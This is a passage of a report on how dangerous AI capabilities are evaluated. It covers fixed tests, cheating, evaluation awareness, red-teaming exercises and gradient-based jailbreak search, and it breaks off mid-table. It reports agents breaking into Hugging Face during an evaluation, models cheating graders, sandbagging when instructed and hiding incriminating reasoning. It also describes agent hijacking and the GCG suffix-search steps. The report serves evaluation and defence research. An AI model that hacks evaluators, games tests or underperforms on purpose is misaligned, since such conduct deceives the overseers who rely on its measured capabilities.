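Scores on the VCT have risen more steadily. The table uses SecureBio's figures.

| Who took the test | Score | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, on their own specialities | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | 52.0% | 100% |
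| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% |

The last figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and is for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running models as agents. The two-point rise from GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much, but the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet is meaningful. SecureBio was surprised that a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had overtaken the median expert as early as February 2024. SecureBio suggests that the answers represent a consensus among experts, and that models identify this consensus better than any one expert because they were trained on so much of what virologists have written.

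### Leaked and faulty questions

Leaked answers can raise a model's score on a fixed test, and faulty questions can lower it. OpenAI found both problems when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming tasks, in February 2026. In each task, a model repairs real software, and automated tests check the repair. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. It also found that, of the 138 tasks it examined that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

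This is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A model that wrote only correct solutions could have failed all of them and scored 84%. The two errors push the score in opposite directions, so it's hard to know what a score such as 80% meant. SWE-bench Verified measures ordinary programming, but a test of hacking graded the same way could have the same faults, and if its questions were secret, fewer people could notice them.

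Evaluators can deal with leaks by writing new questions, as Anthropic recommends, or by removing the leaked material and testing again. Anthropic did the latter with BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information on the web. In one set of results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the model still solved 8. Anthropic needed the rerun to learn that the leaks had hardly affected the overall score, which fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

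Finding faulty questions is harder, because they look like difficult ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers checked their training questions, and the same method would suit tests. A model answers each question several times, and a reviewing model then looks at the question, the official answer and the graded attempts. If several attempts agree with each other but not with the official answer, the official answer may be wrong. If the rejected attempts are reasonable under another reading, the question is ambiguous. The review can also show that the grader gave different marks to equivalent answers.

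This method becomes less reliable as questions get harder, because a model can repeat the same mistake across several attempts. SecureBio has seen a few cases where models' answers consistently differ from the VCT's answer key. When the models do better than the experts who wrote the key, it isn't obvious which answer is correct.

### Ceilings and cheating

A test stops being informative when models get nearly everything right. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on it without its production safeguards, and its successor Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. With a perfect score, Astra might be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test, so that test can still measure improvement.

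AISI has had the same problem estimating time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend, but AISI can't say exactly how much better. Its set has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time.

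AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task because, with no limit, models succeed so often that a time horizon is impossible to calculate. The limit makes models easier to compare but also makes them look less capable than they are, which is a problem when assessing how dangerous they could be. AISI's longer-term solution is to build harder tasks.

Cheating can also make a score misleadingly high. In June 2026, METR, a research non-profit, published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, which differed in how METR treated attempts where the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

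A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, succeeding honestly in 50, failing in 30 and cheating in 20. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluator discards those attempts. None of these is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and discarding the attempts assumes that it would have succeeded about as often as it did in the other attempts. In a test of hacking, finding a hole in the grader might itself be evidence of the skill being tested.

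Capable models can also try to find what the designers have hidden. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. With such models, evaluators have to isolate the test and read records of what the model did, as well as keep questions out of the training data. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and began monitoring some of the others as they ran.

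### Weak elicitation

Other failures make a model look safer than it is. The most common is probably weak elicitation, where the test doesn't give the model the prompts, tools or time it needs.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes a case in which Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, counting one attempt per task. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The extra attempts alone could explain an increase of that size. If a model has a 15% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%.

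The more appropriate figure depends on the threat. Someone using a model to write an attack on software can try many versions and keep the one that works. Someone growing a virus may need weeks to learn that an attempt has failed, and someone attacking a defended network may set off an alarm on the first attempt.

Results also depend on how much computation a model can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and models were still improving as they approached that limit, so the results are a lower bound on what the models can do. That bound can also go out of date quickly, since the newer version of Mythos Preview did better even though no new model had been announced.

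Developers sometimes recognise the problem in their own work. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi discusses a test of whether that model could take harmful one-time actions at the strategically best rate. Anthropic concluded that it had under-elicited the model enough to weaken its confidence in the result. The remedy is to spend more on elicitation and report the score at several budgets, so that readers can see whether it has levelled off.

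### Proxies that overstate the danger

A model may also do well on the proxy task without helping much with the real one. SecureBio says the VCT doesn't measure how hazardous a model is. The questions cover standard laboratory methods. A novice might not know enough to ask them, or might lack the manual skill to use the answers.

The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026), a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They attempted tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

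The models made no clear difference to the main result. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. On growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

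When the trial took place in the summer of 2025, o3 was already outscoring 94% of experts on the VCT, yet novices with a model performed far below expert level. But the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. The interval includes both a 25% fall and a rise of more than 150%, and only about four people in one group and five in the other completed the core tasks. The models are now more than a year old.

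Cyber ranges are also imperfect proxies for real attacks. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, lack security tools that many companies use, and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. Cyber ranges are easier to improve than biological proxies because researchers can add defenders to a simulation, as AISI plans to do. A better proxy for biological risk requires more trials with people in laboratories, and these trials are so slow that the models may be obsolete before the results appear.

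### Single prompts and conversations

Many fixed tests send the model one message and grade one reply. In its November post, Anthropic argued that such tests miss problems that develop in conversation. In one of its examples, a user asks a series of questions, apparently to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems innocent, but together they could be preparation for a romance scam.

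*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave three assistants the same messages, which contained signs that a user might be at risk. Responses included an appropriate intervention 87.5% of the time when the messages were combined into one prompt, 50.0% when they were spread over a five-turn conversation, and 41.7% when each was sent separately. A test that used only the combined prompt would have greatly overstated how often the assistants intervened in conversation. The paper cautions that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the signs out, so something else may explain part of the gap.

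Similar differences appear when the user is an attacker. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models and found that between 2.19% and 64.91% of single-prompt attacks succeeded, depending on the model. For attacks over several turns, the range was 7.89% to 88.30%. In its work on fraud, AISI found that models helped more when a request was split into harmless-looking questions, though overall they gave little practical help with complex crimes.

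These experiments mostly measure propensities and safeguards. A single prompt may be enough to test whether a model understands virology if the evaluator has a version that doesn't refuse. Conversation matters more for testing capability when the task itself takes many exchanges, such as guiding a novice through a failed experiment.

To fix this, Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails if it behaves inappropriately at any point. This is more realistic, but the test is less fixed because each model receives different messages. Evaluators can keep the scenario, the simulated user's instructions and the grading rule constant, and run each scenario several times to average out the differences. The resulting method is close to automated red-teaming.

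### Evaluation awareness

All of these remedies assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that can tell it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, might behave differently.

Researchers measure this ability in three main ways. They can show a model transcripts from both tests and real use, and ask it how likely each one is to be a test. They can read the model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. With white-box access, they can look for patterns in the model's internal signals that appear when it recognizes a test, including when it doesn't mention the test.

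The usual measure of how well a model recognizes tests from transcripts is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites later research that found this ability grows with model size.

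These figures depend a good deal on the method. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built a tool for measuring how well models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is. They found that the choice of model used to produce the transcripts of real use accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the measurements and could change how the tested models ranked. They also found that a prompt chosen for working well on one model could leave another performing barely better than chance. A low result may therefore be another case of under-elicitation, caused by the way the researchers asked.

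The rates for Anthropic's 2026 models are considerable, though hard to compare:

- For Claude Mythos Preview, *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives a rate of about 29% of audit scenarios, based on internal signals.
- Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models.
- For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates significant and says that the model doesn't always put its awareness into words.

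*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* notes that the model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors by one measure, but less often by another, which came from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. Anthropic believed the first measure. Counting such remarks may also become less useful as models gain control over their written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

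Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Anthropic saw only modest effects in Opus 4.8. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse, though deception and power-seeking changed little. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

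The evidence so far on test awareness mostly concerns propensities. A model that detects it is being tested has no obvious reason to do worse on virology questions, and might even try harder. Test awareness undermines a capability score only if the model also has some reason to hide what it can do and enough control over its performance to hide it.

Fixed tests are especially prone to this problem. Real users make spelling mistakes, change their minds and leave out details. A set of 322 carefully edited questions with numbered options doesn't look like real use, and keeping the questions secret doesn't disguise their format. Because every question has the same format, a model that recognises one can probably recognise them all. A human red-teamer who suspects that the model has noticed can change the approach, but an evaluator who did that halfway through a fixed test could no longer compare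 scores.

The main remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic added a program to Petri that checks at each turn whether the simulated user is behaving plausibly, and rewrote Petri's scenarios by hand. Anthropic expects this to reduce unspoken awareness of being tested too, but has no firm evidence yet of how much. Realism is easier for a coding task, which can use a company's real files, than for a question about growing a dangerous virus, which few ordinary users would ask.

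### The five cases

Fixed tests work well when a model shows a capability openly. They detected the gains in virology and hacking. Leaks, cheating and weak proxies can make a capability look greater or more dangerous than it is, but evaluators can check for all three.

A model that refuses to answer a question can look as if it doesn't know the answer, because most graders give a refusal no marks. When SecureBio ran a test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio therefore also calculates scores using only the questions a model answers. This helps, but if a model refuses the harder or more dangerous questions, the ones it answers aren't a fair sample. Refusals can also be hard to identify. On one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 included a refusal in every run but often went on to supply much of what the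 task required.

Testing a version without refusals is a better solution. In one SecureBio task, the model has to design genetic sequences that get past DNA sellers' screening systems. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol intended for release refused outright. The version without refusals usually found a way past one commercial system, although SecureBio says the method would be inconvenient in practice.

A low score by itself is almost no evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the capability may only be suppressed. The best unlearned model in the experiments by Che and colleagues seemed to be guessing until they tampered with it. But the same fixed test detected both the loss and the recovery, so fixed tests are still useful if the evaluator also tries to bring the capability back.

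Capabilities that a model withholds are the hardest for these tests to detect. If a model recognises the test and deliberately answers wrongly, its score looks the same as that of a model that doesn't know the answers. Adding questions, keeping them more secret and narrowing the margin of error don't help. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when instructed to do so.

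An under-elicited capability may appear if the evaluator reruns the test with more attempts, better tools or a larger budget. If the score keeps rising with the budget, as AISI found at 100 million tokens, the model can probably do more than the test has shown. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, though a new tool or a better prompt could still raise it.

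## Manual red-teaming

Human red-teamers can follow up on anything odd in an answer, so they can find problems that nobody thought to write a test question about. But they are worse than fixed tests at measuring how common those problems are.

An early large-scale example is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic. They hired 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with language models and try to make them behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated how well the attack had gone. The project collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with different kinds of safety training. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no clear trend with size.

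The attacks drew out responses ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. When other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, they often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Crowdworkers would have even more trouble judging whether instructions for growing a virus were correct, so red-teaming for dangerous capabilities now relies mostly on specialists.

### Experts, attackers and competitions

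In some exercises, subject experts judge whether a model's answers would help someone cause real harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes one by SecureBio, which had two pre-release versions of the model for about a week in April 2026, with the filters for biological content switched off. SecureBio ran its fixed tests and also held open-ended conversations with the models. The models could plan experiments that an ambitious postdoctoral researcher might attempt, and could make sense of conflicting papers. They also recognised high-risk requests and answered them only briefly and in general terms. SecureBio didn't systematically try to get around this caution, so it couldn't say how well the caution would hold up against a determined user.

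In other exercises, specialists in attacking AI systems test the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They are most interested in universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all of the harmful requests in a category. OpenAI's reason, given in its account of the safeguards on GPT-5.6, is that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make slow and expensive progress.

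Developers also run open competitions and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI invited selected applicants to try to solve a series of biological safety challenges with a single jailbreak. A bounty can attract people with unusual ideas whom the developer might not have thought to hire. But the developer has less control over how hard participants try, and they may keep a good attack to themselves if the prize is too small.

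### From recruitment to retest

In May 2025, AISI began one of the better-documented exercises, testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the process.

The organisers first choose the red-teamers. AISI's team included specialists in both attacking AI models and biosecurity. A red-teamer who knows no biology may not recognise a dangerous answer, and a biologist who has never attacked a model may give up after the first few refusals.

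The team then needs instructions on what to look for and what counts as a success. OpenAI gave AISI its internal guidance on biological misuse. For some of the later exercises on GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the harmful requests and the criteria for judging the answers.

The developer also decides how much access to give. AISI could use prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI switched off individual protections so that AISI could test the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. This access made the work much more efficient. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so some of the weaknesses AISI found would have been much harder for them to find.

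The time available for manual red-teaming varies widely. SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5, while AISI worked with OpenAI through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting about once a week. Three other campaigns that OpenAI ran to test its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours in total.

Testers have to record each finding in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the prompts, the answers and the exact version of the system. The developer or an independent expert then grades it. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant PhDs submitted 110 attempted attacks on ChatGPT Agent, of which 16 (about 15%) exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Skilled testers don't choose their attempts at random, so an attacker's success rate could differ from this figure.

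The developer then fixes what it can. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or trained its filters further. For example, AISI found settings that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed them.

Finally, the testers attack the repaired system, and the process starts again. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. An ordinary user who tried the same thing would probably have lost their account before finishing.

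### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much the result of a red-teaming exercise can depend on the system and the people involved. They are filters that check what users send to a model and what it writes back. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty for a prototype of the classifiers. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much extra computation to be practical in a product.

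Anthropic then built a more practical version. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. In February 2025, the company invited the public to attack this version in a demonstration with eight levels. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

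The two exercises took a similar number of hours but led to opposite conclusions. The filters had become more lenient, which may explain the difference. But the participants, the questions and the rules had also changed, so we can't tell how much each change mattered.

Government teams at AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also attacked several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. They found universal jailbreaks and ways to disguise harmful text with ciphers, and Anthropic changed the filters' design as a result.

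In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. This result is encouraging, but the standard error formula for fixed tests doesn't apply to it because the attempts weren't a random sample of possible attacks, and many were probably variations on the same few ideas.

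### Six hours with GPT-5.5

When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse in 2026, it found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had provided, including in long tasks where the model used tools. Developing the jailbreak took six hours of expert work.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI for retesting had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final configuration worked. OpenAI published the result with the model's release on 23 April. It also reported that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other external cyber campaigns. That is useful evidence about attacks OpenAI already knew of, but not about how long AISI would have needed to find a new one.

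The time experts need to find a jailbreak is a useful measure because whether they find one no longer distinguishes between models. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models.

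The measure is rough, because a second team might have needed two hours for GPT-5.5, or twenty, depending on its skill, access and luck. The time also depends on the type of request. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so the six hours for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards can't be fairly compared with a time for another model's biological safeguards.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

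In July 2025, a CAISI team was working on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer and browse websites for its user. The team found something that a fixed test would probably have missed. CAISI received early access, which helped it understand how the system worked, and later attacked the released product.

The team found two security flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

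A test that checked each flaw separately would have recorded both as harmless. CAISI found the attack because its team knew about both conventional computer security and AI, and kept working on flaws it had initially dismissed. The team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Although the attack was hard to find, the weakness was easy to fix because it was in a particular product and not in what the model had learned.

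### What people add

People can find new types of failure, as CAISI did, and are also good at judging which known methods might work together. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test that combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 expert-guided ones. Neither approach found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

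People can also test a model over a long conversation. An expert can ask it to plan an experiment, report that a step has failed, and judge whether its advice on what to do next makes sense. If the answers sound confident but seem unfounded, the expert can ask different questions.

Perhaps most importantly, experts can judge whether a jailbroken model's answer is correct and useful or merely sounds convincing. But a virologist may miss a mistake about equipment they have never used, and some instructions look correct but fail when someone tries them. Experts also disagree considerably about how much AI adds to biological risk.

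### How instructions shape the findings

A red team's findings depend partly on what its organisers tell it to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including how precisely they named the harm, whether they gave examples, and how much time they allowed, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises that supposedly test the same system for the same harm may therefore have little in common.

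The researchers then ran an experiment to see how much this matters. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers, including the one by Ganguli and colleagues, and had a language model rewrite each for three types of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest also named a particular poison. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts for each set and used them against five open models, making 22,500 attacks. The attacker, the method for refining its prompts and the AI grader stayed the same.

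The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, out of the 20,812 with usable answers.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of the harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Some differences were larger than the averages show. Against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but those aimed at the named poison succeeded only 5.3%. The specific request seems to have triggered the model's refusals. For psychological harm, however, the most specific instructions succeeded most often. An organiser who assigns the whole team to the most frightening topic may therefore get a reassuringly low success rate, even though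 the model would have failed on something broader.

The type of harm affected the odds of success nearly as much as the target model did. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in harm type altered the odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target model.

The main weakness of the experiment is that no people took part. An AI model followed instructions taken from human exercises, and a person might read them quite differently. The results for length, examples and definitions are also less reliable than those for the type and detail of harm, because the researchers didn't vary the first three features independently. With only five original texts, something else about the texts could explain the differences. However, the same patterns appeared when a more advanced model carried out the attacks.

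Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers publish their instructions, or at least describe them in detail if the full text would help attackers. This seems right even if the effects on people turn out to be smaller, since readers can't interpret "we found nothing" without knowing what the team was looking for.

### Coverage, repetition and uplift

Even with the instructions, readers can't know what share of the problem a red-teaming exercise covered. A fixed test has a known number of questions, but nobody can list everything a red team could have tried, though the team can list everything it did try.

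Manual exercises are also hard to repeat. Returning testers already know the attacks they found the first time, and new testers bring different skills. The system may have changed too. The versions of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested, for example, differed slightly from the one OpenAI released.

A more basic limitation is that red-teaming rarely measures uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that exercises usually end once the model has produced something harmful, so testers don't find out whether a user could have acted on it, or whether they could have done just as well with a search engine.

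To measure this, they recommend comparing how well people do a task with ordinary tools, how well the AI does it alone, and how well people do it with the AI. The main result is a ratio:

uplift ratio = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

If 10% of people can complete a task without a model and 30% can complete it with one, the uplift ratio is 3. The people may just be passing on the model's answers if the model alone also succeeds 30% of the time, but if they do better than the model alone, they must be contributing something themselves.

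The ratio can be misleading when few people succeed. A rise in the success rate from 10% to 50% gives a ratio of 5, but so does a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that the model gives people a new capability. This could easily be a false alarm if the comparison group is small, because even if none of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%.

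A good uplift study needs many participants and can take months, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices showed. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, but many existing studies are too small for that. Developers can't run a trial like this for every worrying answer. Manual red-teaming can help them decide which tasks to test in a trial, though it can't replace the trial itself.

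### Turning findings into fixed tests

Once a red team has found an attack, a developer can use it again on every later model. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak test with a harder one based on red-teaming exercises, in which the attacker adapts over several turns. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

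Outside organisations use standard sets of attacks to compare models from different developers. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures prompt injection, the type of attack used to hijack ChatGPT Agent. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, up to 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weakened under sustained pressure. Comparing so many models under the same conditions would have been very hard in a single manual exercise.

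The conversion loses some of what made the attacks informative. If a test replays a red-teamer's messages word for word, the later messages may not make sense if a new model answers differently. OpenAI's adaptive attackers partly solve this. A grader also has to reduce an expert's opinion of a long conversation to a pass or a fail, which may hide whether the answer was useful.

Known attacks also become less informative over time, because developers can train their models to resist them. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling" for this reason. The standard tests whether a model resists attacks anyone can look up, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to a new one.

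Comparing an old model with its successor can be misleading if testers built the test set from attacks that worked on the old model. The old model will do badly almost by definition, and the new one may look better just because it fails in different places. If some of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks came from attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between 59% and 91.5% could overstate how much harder Astra is to jailbreak. Red-teaming both models afresh, with the same people and the same amount of time, would be a fairer comparison.

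### The five cases

When a model shows a capability openly, a fixed test usually measures it more precisely than a red team can. Experts can still help by checking whether the model's answers would be useful outside the test.

Manual red-teaming works best on capabilities that a model refuses to use, because testers set out to get past refusals. Getting past one can take hours, though, so when CAISI's experts tried GPT-5.5 on hacking tasks, they switched from the release version to one with reduced refusals whenever the model refused. They judged GPT-5.5 only slightly more capable on these tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex. Testers who use a jailbreak need to check that the dangerous information came from the model and not from their own prompt, because answer forcing can be mistaken for a discovery.

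People are much less likely to recover a suppressed capability by talking to the model. In experiments by Che and colleagues, even the best input attack barely worked on the model where unlearning had been most successful.

A withheld capability is difficult for people to detect too. Human testers can make their questions look more natural than those in a fixed test, but repeated attempts to get dangerous information are also a sign of testing. In tests of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, the model showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 22.1% of samples. It didn't deliberately lower its scores in tests that gave it a reason to. But in one of these, it showed signs of recognising the evaluation in 52% of samples, so its good behaviour is hard to interpret. A tester might become suspicious if a model fails at something easier than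 a task it has just completed, but couldn't easily prove that the failure was deliberate.

Human testers have an advantage in finding under-elicited capabilities because they can notice when a model nearly succeeds and work out what it needs, such as another tool or a hint about where it went wrong. Their results depend on patience as well as skill. If CAISI had stopped when the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent looked harmless, its report would have understated what an attacker could do with them.

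## Gradient-based search for harmful inputs

Human red-teamers have to guess which changes to a prompt will make a harmful response more likely, but someone with the model's weights can use gradients to estimate this. Gradient-based search does so repeatedly, changing the prompt a little each time. Unlike fine-tuning, which also uses gradients, it leaves the weights unchanged.

### The objective

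Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known method. They take a harmful request and add some extra tokens, called a suffix. The request stays the same while the search changes the suffix to make a target output more probable. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole target is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The search tries to minimise a quantity called the loss:

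loss = −log p(target | request + suffix)

The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the target, 0.69 if the probability is 50%, and 4.6 if it is 1%.

Zou and colleagues chose as their target a short opening in which the model agrees to help and repeats the request, because a model that has started an answer this way usually continues it. A full set of harmful instructions would be a poor target, because there are many ways to word an answer and the suffix would only suit one request. A single agreeable word would be too short, because the suffix could produce it by changing the request to something harmless, such as a request for a joke.

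### Searching over words

Gradients are most useful for inputs that can change by small amounts, such as the brightness of a pixel, but words can't be changed this way. An attacker also can't try every combination of tokens, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. Even testing every way to swap a single token in one suffix would mean running the model 640,000 times.

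The method that Zou and colleagues developed, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to decide which swaps are worth testing:

1. For each position in the suffix, the program calculates a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary took that position.
2. It makes a shortlist for each position of the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. It picks 512 swaps at random from the shortlists and runs the model on each to find the exact loss.
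4. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and starts again, for 500 rounds in the main experiments.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes only what happens near the current token, and a swap can be a big jump. A toy example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a tiny model reads one word about the weather and suggests something to do, and the target output is "picnic". Its vocabulary has five words, and it represents each by a single number: freezing is 0, chilly is 1, mild is 2, warm is 3 and scorching is 6. (Real models represent each token by a long list of numbers, called an embedding.) Suppose the loss is:

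loss = 0.2 + 0.3 × (number − 3)²

The search starts from "chilly", where the loss is 1.4 and the probability of "picnic" is about 25%. The slope of the loss there is 0.6 × (1 − 3), or −1.2. The program estimates the effect of a swap by multiplying this slope by the distance between the two words.

| New word | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss | Probability of "picnic" after the swap |
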